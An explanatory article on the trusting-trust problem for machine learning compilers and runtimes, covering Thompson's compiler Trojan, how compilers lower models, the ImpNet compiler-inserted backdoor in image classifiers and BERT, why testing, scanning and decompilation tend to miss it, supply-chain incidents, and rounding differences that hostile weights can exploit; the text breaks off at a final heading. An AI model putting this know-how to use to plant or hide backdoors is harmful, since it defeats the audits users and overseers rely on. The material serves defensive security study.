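# The trusting-trust problem for machine learning compilers and runtimes

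## Thompson's compiler attack and the path from a model file to running code

The trusting-trust problem in computer security arises because people write and review programs as source code, but computers run the machine code that a compiler produces from it. A compromised compiler can add code to a program that even a careful reading of the program's source will not reveal.

Machine learning has the same gap between what people inspect and what runs. People who examine a neural network for hidden behaviour usually examine a file that holds the weights (the numbers set by training) and often a computation graph, which lists the operations on arrays of numbers ("tensors") and how their inputs and outputs connect. To answer a user's request, however, the device runs machine code. A machine learning compiler such as XLA, TVM, TorchInductor or TensorRT generates much of that code from the graph.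 The rest comes from libraries of ready-made kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, or several merged ones, on a graphics processor (GPU) or other accelerator. A runtime loads the code and the weights and runs the model on the device. "Toolchain" here means all the software between the inspected model and the running one, including drivers and firmware.

### Two Trojan horses in a C compiler

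*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) gave the problem its name and its standard example. In this Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, co-creator of UNIX, described what he called "the cutest program I ever wrote".

Thompson had altered the UNIX C compiler to check the source code it compiled for a pattern that occurs in the login command. When it found a match, the compiler produced a login program that accepted either the user's real password or a particular password that Thompson knew. At this stage the attack was weak, because anyone who read the compiler's source would see the extra lines and could remove them by deleting them and recompiling the compiler.

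Thompson relied on two facts to hide the attack's code. A program can print an exact copy of its own source that includes any amount of extra code, and the C compiler is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next. His harmless illustration was the vertical tab, which C programmers write as \v. A compiler that does not yet support \v rejects source code that defines \v as \v. The programmer therefore first defines \v as character 11 in the compiler's source, compiles it, installs the result, and then changes the source back to the circular definition. The number 11 then no longer appears in the source, but every new compiler has it because the previous binary supplies it.

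A Trojan horse can persist in the same way. Thompson added another pattern, which matched the compiler's own source, and replacement code that inserted both Trojan horses. He compiled the altered source once, installed the binary as the official compiler, and removed the alterations from the source. Anyone who rebuilt the compiler from the clean source with that binary got a bugged compiler, and the login command stayed bugged "with no trace in source anywhere".

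Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He used a compiler for his attack, but an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode would also have worked, and he expected such bugs to be harder to detect at lower levels. He credited the idea to an Air Force critique of the security of Multics, an earlier operating system. Defences came later, including one in Wheeler's 2009 dissertation.

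### One layer, from checkpoint to machine code

A single layer of a network is enough to show where such a compiler would sit. The layer computes

y = max(0, xW + b)

where x is a batch of inputs, W a matrix of weights, b a row of numbers called the bias, and max(0, ·) the activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Say that x has 32 rows of 1,024 numbers and that W has 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns.

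The checkpoint, the file that training produces, holds W and b, about 4.2 million numbers. A plain weights file contains no instructions for using them. The instructions are in the model's program code or in a graph that an exporter writes. In this example, the graph has three nodes: multiply, add and activate.

The simplest way to run the graph is eager execution, which runs one operation at a time. The multiplication kernel writes its result, 32 × 4,096 numbers, to the device's main memory. The addition kernel reads them back and writes new ones, and the activation kernel does the same. An array of this size is therefore transferred to or from memory five times, although the user needs only the final result. Much of a machine learning compiler's work goes into avoiding such transfers.

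The compiler turns the model into machine code through a series of intermediate forms, called intermediate representations (IRs). *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) divides this work between a front end and a back end. The front end converts the model into a high-level IR and applies optimizations that suit any hardware. The back end then lowers the result to a form closer to machine code and tunes it for one device. Apache TVM's *Design and Architecture* describes the stages of one open-source compiler in enough detail to follow the layer through them.

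TVM's graph IR, Relax, still has the three operations as three nodes. One pass replaces each node with a call to a function in TensorIR, a low-level IR that spells out loops, memory accesses and threads. Other passes perform fusion, which merges the three functions into one kernel. Without its hardware details the kernel looks like this:

```
for i in 0..31:
    for j in 0..4095:
        total = 0
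        for k in 0..1023:
            total += x[i,k] * W[k,j]
        y[i,j] = max(0, total + b[j])
```

The running total stays in the processor, and only the finished y goes to memory. TVM then applies a schedule, which cuts the loops into tiles, spreads them over threads and picks vector instructions. A search program can choose the schedule. Even a harmless reordering of the additions in the inner loop can change how the sum rounds, and so alter the last digits of y.

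TVM produces machine code with the help of other compilers. For ordinary processors it passes its output to LLVM, an open-source compiler framework, and for NVIDIA's GPUs it can generate CUDA C source code for another compiler. Those downstream compilers make low-level decisions such as register allocation, which assigns values to the processor's few fast storage slots. TVM can also hand parts of the graph to vendor libraries such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS. When the model runs, a small virtual machine with four instructions (call, return, go to, if) steps through the program but does no arithmetic itself.

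XLA, which serves the frameworks PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, takes a similar path. According to OpenXLA's *XLA architecture*, it accepts graphs in a format called StableHLO, converts them to its own graph IR, HLO, and fuses operations, first independently of the hardware and then for the specific target. Its back ends may replace groups of operations with calls to optimized libraries. They then emit LLVM's IR, from which LLVM produces the code. OpenXLA's *XLA Terminology* notes that some GPU kernels instead go through the compiler for Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. Code for TPUs, Google's accelerators, takes a separate route. Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026), in *XLA from the Trenches*, describe a low-level IR named LLO between HLO and the final "bundles" of instructions that the chip executes together. XLA is open source, but it is less clear how much of the TPU route is.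 Toulme, in *From JAX to VLIW*, calls HLO heavily open source but mentions only "some open sourcing" for the front end of the TPU compiler.

TorchInductor is part of PyTorch and is also open source. According to the PyTorch team's post introducing it, the compiler takes graphs captured from a running Python program, represents them as loops, and generates Triton code for GPUs and C++ for CPUs. It also attaches guards, which are conditions on things like tensor sizes, and recompiles when a guard fails. One model may therefore have several compiled programs, and which one runs depends on the input.

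The core of NVIDIA's TensorRT is closed source. The public repository, *TensorRT Open Source Software*, contains plugins, sample programs and the parser that reads models in the ONNX exchange format, and building even these requires NVIDIA's prebuilt libraries. TensorRT also compiles models differently. According to NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works*, a builder runs candidate kernels for each layer on the user's GPU, times them, and keeps the fastest. Timings vary between runs, so two builds from the same file can select different kernels and give slightly different outputs, unless the user fixes the choice in advance. The builder produces a binary file, called the engine, that contains nearly all the weights.

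Open-source compilers can also depend on closed software. On NVIDIA hardware, the GPU code from XLA, TVM and TorchInductor normally passes through PTX, an assembly language for an abstract NVIDIA processor. NVIDIA's closed software then translates the PTX into instructions for a particular chip, so someone who read all the public source would still not have read the program that writes the machine code.

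### Where an inspection of the file stops

An inspector who has the weights and the graph can list every operation, look for branches that should not be there, and compute what the model should return for any input. The weights and graph determine the function that the file describes, up to rounding, but they do not constrain the code that a compiler later produces from the file.

An inspector needs a toolchain to run a model, whether to watch its internal values or to search for a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition an attacker has chosen). Inspectors often use eager execution with library kernels. Their findings apply to the deployed version only if it behaves the same way as the model did in the inspected run.

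Comparing the compiled file with the original by eye is rarely possible. Chen and colleagues give a tiny case, which they compiled with TVM. The model multiplies its input by 0.1 and adds 0.3; a following step subtracts 0.1 and divides by √1.0. The compiler works out the constants in advance:

((0.1 × x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0  ⇒  0.1 × x + 0.2

An auditor who looked for the bias of 0.3 in the compiled version would not find it, even though nothing would be wrong. Real programs are much larger. Cano and colleagues sampled about 200,000 graphs from Google's production systems, and more than 40 percent had over 10,000 nodes, even with each fused kernel counted as a single node. Some of those kernels contained thousands of operations. Their intermediate values stay on the chip, so ordinary debugging tools cannot read them.

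In security engineering, the trusted computing base of an assurance is the set of components whose failure or malicious behavior would make the assurance false. "Trusted" means that the assurance depends on these components, whether or not they are trustworthy. The size of the base depends on the claim. For "this file contains no backdoor", it is the inspector's tools and methods. For "the service that answers users contains no backdoor", it also includes the exporter, compilers, kernel libraries, runtime, driver, firmware and chip, along with whatever compiled all that software.

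### How much of Thompson's attack carries over

Thompson's login Trojan can be adapted to machine learning compilers with almost no change. It was essentially one rule, which made the compiler emit different code when the source matched a pattern. Machine learning compilers contain many legitimate rules of this kind. XLA, for example, replaces recognized groups of operations with library calls. A malicious rule would match a model instead of the login command, and researchers have built a working example called ImpNet.

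None of these four compilers can reinsert a backdoor by compiling itself, because they accept tensor graphs and a compiler's source code is not a tensor graph. XLA is written mostly in C++, and GitHub lists a copy of OpenXLA's repository as 87.4 percent C++ and 0.9 percent Python. OpenXLA's *Build from source* requires the C++ compiler clang when a user builds XLA for ordinary processors outside a prepared container. Apache TVM's *Install from Source* requires LLVM and a C++ compiler, which can be GCC, clang, Apple's clang or Microsoft's Visual Studio.

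Suppose an attacker has planted a malicious rule in the XLA binary that a company uses. If the company rebuilds XLA from clean source with an honest clang, the rule is gone. For the rule to survive the rebuild, the attacker must also control clang, which is written in C++ and, like Thompson's C compiler, can compile itself. The bugged clang would have to reinsert the Trojan when it recognizes its own source and insert the malicious rule when it recognizes XLA's. XLA would then apply the rule when it compiles a model. This chain involves one more program than Thompson's and is more fragile, since XLA's developers keep changing the source that the bugged clang has to recognize. The attack is still possible, and reading the source of XLA or clang would not reveal it.

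Slides by Ansel describe TorchInductor as "a pure python compiler", so users install readable source, and there is no build step in which to hide a change. But it needs a Python interpreter to run, and the standard interpreter is a compiled C program. When TorchInductor targets a CPU, it also generates C++ that a compiler on the user's machine must compile. A compromised compiler could tamper with the model's kernels without altering TorchInductor. Outsiders cannot rebuild TensorRT's core, so they depend on whatever tools NVIDIA used to build it.

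In practice, few attackers would need self-reinsertion, which is meant to defeat people who rebuild their tools. An attacker who controls a binary can compromise the users who install it without that step. According to OpenXLA's repository, people who do not work on the compiler do not need to build it, and NVIDIA offers TensorRT as a prebuilt package that installs with one command.

At Google, Cano and colleagues use large groups of AI agents to find bugs in the TPU compiler and draft fixes. If the models behind those agents run on TPUs, programs that the compiler produced are helping to modify it. This loop only partly resembles Thompson's attack, because the changes arrive as visible source and the compiler's maintainers must approve each one.

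### Three grades of sameness

Chen and colleagues give three definitions of what it means for a compiled model to be "the same" as the original. They write M for the original model, C for the compiled one and 𝒳 for the set of allowed inputs. The model is a classifier, so M(x) is a list of scores, one for each category, and the model's decision is the category with the highest score, written argmax M(x).

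**Identical outputs on all inputs** (semantic equivalence):

M(x) = C(x) for every x in 𝒳

**Identical decisions on all inputs** (decision equivalence):

argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) for every x in 𝒳

**Identical decisions on tested inputs** (observable decision equivalence):

argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) for every x in a finite subset of 𝒳, usually a random sample

Each grade is strictly stronger than the one below it. Chen and colleagues compiled three image classifiers with PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, for a total of 18 combinations. For each combination, they compared the original model with the compiled version on 100 random test images. Some scores differed in every combination, always by less than one part in a million, so none achieved identical outputs, but the decisions agreed on every image.

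That agreement is limited evidence that the two versions behave identically. If 100 random inputs produce no disagreement, the usual 95 percent confidence bound still allows the two versions to disagree on about 3 percent of inputs of that kind. The test gives no information about other kinds of input, and a backdoor's trigger is normally an input that no random sample would contain. Testing every input is impossible, because a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size in the smallest of these datasets, can take around 10^7398 different values.

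The definitions also assume that C(x) is fixed, which is not quite true. NVIDIA warns that a TensorRT engine may return different outputs for the same input depending on its position in a batch and the other inputs in that batch. A test that requires identical outputs could therefore fail even when it compares the compiled model with itself. For a language model, the natural counterpart of a decision is the choice of the next token, or piece of text. A single disagreement can lead to others because each chosen token becomes part of the input for later ones.

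### Three causes of a difference

If the tool that compiles a model is malicious, the compiled model can differ from the one that was inspected, as in Thompson's attack. The weights and graph are clean, so examining them will not reveal the problem, and every model that passes through the tool is exposed. The remedy is to establish where the tool came from or to check its output independently.

An attack can also be hidden in a model's weights, even when the compiler has not been tampered with. Chen and colleagues used official, unmodified compilers to compile models they had prepared, which behaved normally before compilation but had a working backdoor afterwards. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's toolchain, because the victim only has to download the model and compile it. The compiler contributes only its ordinary rounding differences, so proving that the compiler's binary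 matches its source would not stop the attack.

A compiler can also produce wrong code without an attacker, because of a bug. The relevant bugs here are silent miscompilations, in which the compiler accepts a correct program and emits code that runs to completion but computes something else. Cano and colleagues trace cases on TPUs to causes such as an off-by-one error in the bounds of a tile or an algebraic simplification that does not always hold. In production, these miscompilations can be mistaken for unstable training or a drop in the model's quality. The first difficulty in catching them is telling a wrong answer from the small deviations that correct compilers routinely produce.

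## A compiler that inserts a backdoor into a clean model

In the closest counterpart to Thompson's attack, the weights and graph are clean, and the compiler adds the backdoor while it produces the machine code. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues first demonstrated this in *ImpNet* (2022, published at the security conference SaTML in 2024), using a modified copy of TVM. Their backdoor makes the model return an output the attacker chose when the input contains a particular pattern. Earlier researchers had tampered with models after compilation, and one had attacked a runtime to make it create files on the host machine, but none had used the compilation step itself.

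### Who would have to be malicious

Clifford and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the compiler, or at least the part that serves one kind of hardware. They describe three ways this could affect a user.

The user may download a model that someone else has already compiled. This is common because an application that contains a model usually ships at least part of it as compiled code. In that case, the user has only the malicious compiler's output to examine.

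The user may instead compile the model with a malicious compiler binary. The user may have installed it, it may have come with the device, or a deployment company may run it as a service. Clifford and colleagues expect this to work on most users, since few people audit a compiler's source and check that the binary matches it. Users can't do this for TensorRT's core, because its source is closed.

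The attacker may also write a new backend or optimization pass, hide the malicious code in it, and submit it to an existing compiler project. Whether this works depends on the project's reviewers. Some reviewers may read every line, while others may accept binary files or check only that the new code performs as expected.

### Where a backdoor can enter and where it shows

Clifford and colleagues also mapped the machine learning pipeline, marking 24 places where an attacker could insert a backdoor and 24 points from which a defender could look for one. The table groups them.

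| Part of the pipeline | Where a backdoor can enter | What a defender can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collection, cleaning, splitting, preprocessing, sampling | The data after each of these steps |
| Architecture | Design of the model | Its settings and its program code |
| Training | Initial weights, training settings, the training run, later changes to the weights such as quantization (storing them at lower precision) | The weights before training, after training and after those changes |
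| Compilation | Translation into a graph, optimization, lowering, generation of machine code | The compiler's source code and the model in each IR |
| Deployment | Compiled code, runtime, operating system, hardware, inputs | The same components, and the model's outputs |

ImpNet inserts its backdoor during compilation. The IRs give a defender the closest view of that stage, but the compiler itself normally prints them, and a malicious compiler could print a clean version.

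### What the demonstration achieved

The compiled models gave the attacker's chosen output on every input with the trigger and lost no accuracy on clean inputs. The effect on speed and resource use was negligible. In one example, a text filter flagged a passage from *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as harmful but passed it once it contained the trigger, although the two versions looked alike to a reader.

ImpNet's perfect scores are not especially remarkable. Its backdoor is ordinary program logic that checks for a condition, whereas a backdoor in the weights has to be learned or fitted, and may fail on some inputs or impair the model's normal performance. Two earlier attacks on image classifiers in Clifford and colleagues' comparison also averaged 100 percent success with no loss of accuracy, so ImpNet's contribution was inserting the backdoor during compilation.

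ImpNet demonstrated the attack on image classifiers and on BERT, a language model used here to classify text. With a classifier, the attacker only has to replace one answer with another. Controlling long generated text or an agent's series of actions would take more than a fixed answer, and ImpNet doesn't show how well a compiler could do it.

### Testing from the outside

A tester who can see only inputs and outputs has to find the trigger by luck or search. Clifford and colleagues measure the difficulty in bits of entropy, which is the number of yes-or-no guesses that someone who knows the trigger's general style would have to get right, so each extra bit halves the chance of success.

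Their text trigger has just over 22 bits. Taking 22 as the figure, a random guess succeeds with probability

p = 1 / 2²² = 1 / 4,194,304

or about once in 4.2 million tries. The chance that at least one of n independent tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Chen and colleagues compared compiled models on 100 test images. With that many tries, the chance of finding the trigger is about 1 in 42,000. A million tries raise it to 21 percent, and a tester who wants a 95 percent chance needs about 12.6 million. Searching with ordinary text may work even less well, since Clifford and colleagues found no match for the trigger anywhere in Wikipedia.

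Still, 22 bits gives little protection against a defender who knows the trigger's style. At 1,000 inputs a second, that defender could try all 4.2 million possibilities in about 70 minutes. Clifford and colleagues say their triggers are too random for even such a defender to find, but for the text version they also make the weaker claim that 22 bits would "fend off a casual defender".

The image trigger has 300 bits, which makes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possibilities. A billion machines that each tested a billion images a second would need about 2 × 10⁷² seconds to try them all, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. The tester also can't count on feedback to narrow the search. Many search methods use small changes in a model's output to guide the next guess, and a condition that is either met or not met may not produce any.

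### Why the usual defences miss it

Most defences against backdoors look for poisoned training examples, suspicious weights or odd components in the architecture. They would find nothing in the original model, because it is clean. Some defences go further and repair a model by pruning or retraining it, but the next compilation with the same malicious tool puts the backdoor back.

Metamorphic testing is good at finding compiler bugs but can miss a backdoor. The tester changes a model in ways that should not affect its results, compiles both versions and compares their outputs. If both compiled versions contain the same dormant backdoor, their outputs will match on every input that lacks the trigger. Cryptographic signatures show only that a file came from someone who held the right key, and that person may have unknowingly used a compromised compiler.

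Clifford and colleagues suggest several defences. Users could run the model twice on each input, adding a little random noise the second time, and treat completely different answers as a warning. The noise should destroy the trigger, but this doubles the computation, and a more robust trigger could survive. JPEG compression of incoming images might also disable the version they built, though again a more robust trigger could survive. Compiling each layer separately would keep the compiler from seeing the model's input and output together, but they describe a way around that too. Reading the compiler's source could expose a malicious contribution, but only if someone does it line by line, because automated scanners look for errors such as buffer overflows, which the backdoor code need not contain. They consider none of these defences sufficient, and advise users of safety-critical models to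 reject both precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify.

### Can anyone find it after compilation?

Clifford and colleagues conclude that ImpNet, like some other backdoors, can be detected reliably only at the stage where it is inserted. They base this on a BERT model compiled for an ordinary processor, which they examined with Ghidra, a reverse-engineering tool from the US National Security Agency. The top level of the program looked the same with and without the backdoor. Further down, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a function of about 12,000 lines, which also called three additional functions. The names of those three functions hinted at the backdoor, but an attacker who distributes a precompiled model can remove function names, and Ghidra had already given generic names to 114 functions in that file. Clifford and colleagues judged that someone who knew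 the exact attack could detect it, but that detection was intractable in general.

This is good evidence that reading the machine code by eye is a poor method, but weaker evidence that nothing else would work, because the auditor of a clean model has a complete description of what the program is supposed to compute, which most malware analysts lack.

Decompilers can use that. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (2022) presents a tool, BTD, that recovers a model's operations, their connections and its parameters from programs compiled with TVM and another compiler, Glow. *NeuroDeX* (2025) extends this to TVM programs for 64-bit ARM processors and to eight programs compiled from quantized models. An auditor could decompile the suspect program and compare the result with the original graph. But neither tool has a published test on an ImpNet-style program, and a tool built to recognize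 standard operations might miss code that corresponds to none of them.

Comparing the compiled graph with the reference graph is also difficult. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) recommends automating the comparison, but notes that this often misses logic that an attacker has disguised or spread through the model. A simple comparison would also report the many harmless changes that an honest compiler makes. People do no better unaided. In a user study the paper cites, only 37 percent of professional reviewers noticed an inserted subgraph. A better approach is to check mathematically that the compiled code and the reference graph compute the same function, which equivalence checkers can do for some kernels.

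The claim also overstates the chance of detecting the backdoor at the stage of insertion. If the attacker supplied the compiler as a binary, its source may be unavailable or, as in Thompson's attack, clean. The user is then no better off inspecting the compiler than inspecting the compiled model. "Only at the stage of insertion" describes the tools of 2022 fairly well, but nobody has proved that later detection is impossible.

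### Later attacks on other parts of the toolchain

Later work has found more places to hide a backdoor outside the weights. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) targets diffusion models, which generate images from random noise. The attacker replaces the software that supplies the random numbers and leaves the weights bit-for-bit identical to the official release. The compromised part of the toolchain is a supporting library rather than the compiler.

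*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a backdoor placed in the chat template, a small program distributed with a language model that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. The attack worked on three models in four runtimes, with success rates that differed by less than 5 percent on average from those in the first runtime. Recompiling the original model with an uncompromised compiler removes an ImpNet backdoor, but changing the runtime doesn't remove a malicious template, because the template comes with the model.

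Chen and colleagues, and *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations* (2026) after them, reversed the roles altogether, with hostile weights and an honest compiler.

### How hard is it to get such access?

Attackers have repeatedly put malicious code into machine learning software. In December 2022, someone uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, the main public index of Python software. A component of PyTorch's nightly builds had the same name, and pip, the standard installer, chose the impostor over the real component, according to a record in the vulnerability database AVID. Wiz's *pytorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) reports that Linux users who installed a nightly build with pip between December 25 and 30 ran a program that collected system information and files and sent them out. The impostor's creator denied malicious intent and said that the data had since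 been deleted. The real torchtriton was PyTorch's package of the Triton compiler, which TorchInductor uses to produce GPU code, so the impostor took the place of a component that an ImpNet attacker would want to control.

LiteLLM, a library that connects software to AI models, was compromised twice in 2026. In March, attackers used a stolen access token to publish infected versions. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before administrators quarantined them. It estimates that 40 to 50 percent of all LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version automatically.

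The October compromise is more relevant to signatures. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to a master key that the company had committed to a public repository in May. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company removed the file but did not revoke the key. The attacker then pointed the official release pipeline at a lookalike repository, and the pipeline built, signed and published the result, according to *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (Neely, 2026). The valid signature did not protect users, but rebuilding the release from the genuine source could have exposed the mismatch.

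LiteLLM is not a compiler, but the October malware ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used the library. On an infected machine, that would include any Python program compiling a model. The kind of access Clifford and colleagues assume is therefore realistic, at least for a few hours or days. A few hours could be enough, because a model backdoored during compilation would keep the backdoor after administrators removed the package.

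All three payloads collected files or credentials, which are useful at once and require no knowledge of the victim's models. An ImpNet attacker must want lasting control over a particular model's decisions and be able to get triggered inputs to it after deployment. Fewer attackers fit that description, and they are probably more patient. They might also be harder to catch. PyPI received 13 reports about the March release, but a compiler that only changes the code it emits would have no stolen data to send anywhere. These incidents are weak evidence about the contributed-backend route, since none of the attackers got malicious code past a compiler project's reviewers.

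### Has it happened?

No one has publicly confirmed a case of a compiler inserting a backdoor into a model outside a research demonstration. In their survey, Childress and colleagues call findings by the security company Protect AI suspicious rather than confirmed, and note that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the supposed backdoors. However, the survey also describes the same findings as the "first confirmed examples" of such insertions in the wild.

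The cautious reading is right, because the source they cite for the confirmed cases, Protect AI's *Understanding Model Threats*, is a general explanation of what a scanner warning means and names no compiler or incident. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025, but that total covers every kind of threat the scanner looks for, and the company was still working to reduce false positives. In July 2026, Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* showed the same warning for backdoors in ONNX files on a model listed under NVIDIA's name, again marked only "Suspicious". Even a real hidden branch in an ONNX file would not show whether an exporter had added it or a person had edited the file.

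The lack of cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because scanners of this kind read model files and an ImpNet backdoor is not in the model file.

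## How rounding makes a compiled model differ, and how that can be exploited

Even a compiler without a backdoor changes a model's outputs. It often performs the same additions in a different order than the original program, and because computers round after each addition, the totals can differ in their last digits. These differences are harmless on most inputs, but an attacker who controls only the model's weights can exploit them.

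### Why the order of additions matters

Neural networks usually compute with floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in that each has a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps 24 significant binary digits. Language models often run in 16-bit formats such as FP16, which keeps 11, and BF16, which keeps 8. BF16 can therefore represent every whole number up to 256, but only the even ones from 256 to 512.

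If the exact result of an addition falls between two representable numbers, the processor normally rounds it to the nearer one. If the result is exactly halfway, the usual rule picks the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0. Adding 256, 1 and 1 in BF16 gives two different answers:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

The exact sum 256 + 1 is halfway between 256 and 258 and rounds down to 256, so adding 1 on its own has no effect. Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

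The same thing happens in FP32, but only from 16,777,216 upwards. The error can be large compared with the answer when big numbers cancel. For example, if a = 100,000,000, b = −100,000,000 and c = 1, then in FP32 (a + b) + c is 1, but a + (b + c) is 0, because b + c is −99,999,999, which rounds to −100,000,000.

### What a compiler changes

In the example layer y = max(0, xW + b), each entry of xW is a sum of 1,024 products. A plain loop adds them one after another. A GPU kernel may instead split the sum into four parts of 256 products, give each part to a different group of threads, and add the four subtotals. The mathematical sum is the same, but the rounding happens at different points. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains that some kernels add the subtotals in whatever order the threads finish,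 so even one program on one GPU can give different results from run to run.

Fusion changes the rounding too. Suppose the model stores its numbers in BF16, while the multiplication kernel keeps its running total in FP32, as GPU kernels commonly do. If the total is 257 and the bias is 1, eager execution writes the total to memory in BF16, which rounds it to 256. The next kernel adds 1, and the result rounds back to 256. A fused kernel adds the bias before rounding and writes 258, which BF16 can represent. The compiled version is more accurate here, but its result still differs from that of the eager version an inspector ran.

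Constant folding, in which the compiler works out constants in advance, has a similar effect. TVM used it to reduce Chen and colleagues' small model to 0.1 × x + 0.2. For x = 10, the exact answer is 1.2, but in FP32 the original steps give 1.19999993 and the folded version gives 1.20000005.

The kernel determines the order of additions, and the choice of kernel depends on the GPU, the size of the matrices and sometimes chance. Cooper and colleagues ran the same automatic search for the fastest kernel settings on an NVIDIA A100, L40S and H100. The fastest settings found were the same on all three GPUs for only three of nine matrix shapes. When they repeated the search on a single GPU, the result changed for one of the nine shapes because small variations in timing changed the ranking of settings that were almost equally fast. Results can also vary because tensor cores, the units NVIDIA's GPUs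 use for fast matrix multiplication, round differently from one generation to the next, and NVIDIA does not document their internal rounding.

Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) showed the effect in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* by computing the squared norm (the sum of the squared entries) of a 100 by 100 matrix filled with 0.01. The exact answer is 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. An A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905, because the two GPUs used different kernels, which grouped the additions differently. FP32 numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so the A100's answer is one step below 1 and the H100's is sixteen steps below.

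### When a rounding difference changes the decision

The scores that determine a model's decision are called logits, and the gap between the highest and the second-highest is the logit margin. Let a be the winner, with score z_a, and b any other candidate, with score z_b. Say that compilation changes the two scores by Δ_a and Δ_b. Then b overtakes a exactly when

z_b + Δ_b > z_a + Δ_a

or, after rearranging,

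Δ_b − Δ_a > z_a − z_b

The right-hand side is at least as large as the margin, m. If no score moves by more than δ, the left-hand side is at most 2δ, which happens when b rises by δ and a falls by δ. Therefore

if 2δ < m, the decision cannot change.

The decision is safe as long as every logit moves by less than half the margin. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives both this rule and the exact condition above. With logits of 5.00 and 4.90, the margin is 0.10. Changes of up to 0.04 could at worst produce 4.96 and 4.94, which leaves the winner in place. Changes of 0.06 could produce 4.94 and 4.96, which would flip the decision.

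The rule is stricter than necessary, because many changes larger than half the margin, such as adding 3 to every score, don't change any decision. Finding a δ that holds for every input is harder. Testing gives only the largest change among the inputs tried, so a guarantee needs a mathematical bound on the worst-case error.

### Near-ties in language models

For most tokens a language model generates, the highest-scoring candidate is well ahead of the runner-up. Cooper and colleagues measured this margin, the difference between the top two scores, at 2.6 million positions in text generated by three models using greedy decoding, which always selects the highest-scoring token. The median margin was between 4 and 19, depending on the model. At about 1 percent of positions, however, it was below 0.1, so the top token was at most about 11 percent more likely than the runner-up.

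In BF16, moving from one GPU to another typically changed the margin by 0.063. That is large enough to flip some of the close decisions, and a long answer contains many tokens. If each token has probability p of flipping, the chance of at least one flip in L tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

For small values, the share of positions with a margin below x was roughly 0.1 × x, and only a change in the right direction can flip a decision. The chance of a flip at each token is therefore p ≈ ½ × 0.1 × 0.063, or about 0.3 percent, which gives a 300-token answer about a 60 percent chance of diverging. This estimate is rough, but a more careful version of the calculation came close to the measured rates, with a median ratio of 1.5 between prediction and measurement. In BF16, 31 to 100 percent of test problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs. When the linear layers and other operations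 ran in FP32, at most 0.51 percent did.

Changing the number format has a similar effect on a single GPU. Du and colleagues ran the same models in BF16 and FP16 and found that 49 to 100 percent of prompts led to different outputs. They then examined one small model, TinyLlama, on 100 mathematics problems. Where the outputs first diverged, the median margin between the two leading tokens was about 0.00001, and in 30 of 59 cases the tokens were exactly tied. At comparable positions in outputs that agreed, the median margin was 5.9. Both groups had accumulated about the same rounding error in the earlier layers, so the difference between them was the margin.

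Average scores can hide these differences. On another model, Qwen2.5-3B, Du and colleagues found that 19 of 100 mathematics answers were correct in one format and wrong in the other. Nine were correct only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so the overall scores were almost the same, at 27 and 28 percent. Reasoning models may be especially sensitive to rounding because, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), their two most likely tokens often have almost the same probability.

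Training can widen the margins to a limited extent. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) trained a model to keep its two leading scores further apart. Token flips caused by changes in batch size fell by 35 percent, and the share of outputs that diverged fell from 53.8 to 38.1 percent, but accuracy dropped by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The remaining flips had a median margin of 0.125, the same as before. *MarginGate* (2026) instead rechecks only the steps with small margins. On Llama-3.1-8B, rechecking 18.6 percent of the steps was enough to make the output repeatable.

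### Flips found by search

Image classifiers make one decision per image, so rounding has fewer chances to change the result. Compilation changed no decisions in Chen and colleagues' test on 100 random images. They put the largest deviations at roughly 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², depending on the model, compiler and hardware.

The smallest of those numbers are hard to believe for FP32 scores, since neighbouring FP32 values near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart. The results table lists logarithms without giving the base. If they are natural logarithms, the deviations ran from about 0.00001 to 0.002, which would be more plausible and leave less room for safe margins.

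The researchers did find changed decisions when they searched for them. They compiled 100 of the most popular image models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, using PyTorch's compiler on a GPU. They then altered ordinary photographs to make a model's two highest scores nearly equal, and checked whether the compiled model made a different decision from the original. Some decisions changed in 31 of the 100 models, none of which is known to have been tampered with.

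They then tried to reduce each image to a "trigger" by replacing the least important pixels with random values for as long as the flip survived in at least 80 percent of attempts. The triggers were large. In one case they could discard only 25,373 pixels, about half of a 224 by 224 image, a common size for these models.

### Is a flip at a near-tie a natural backdoor?

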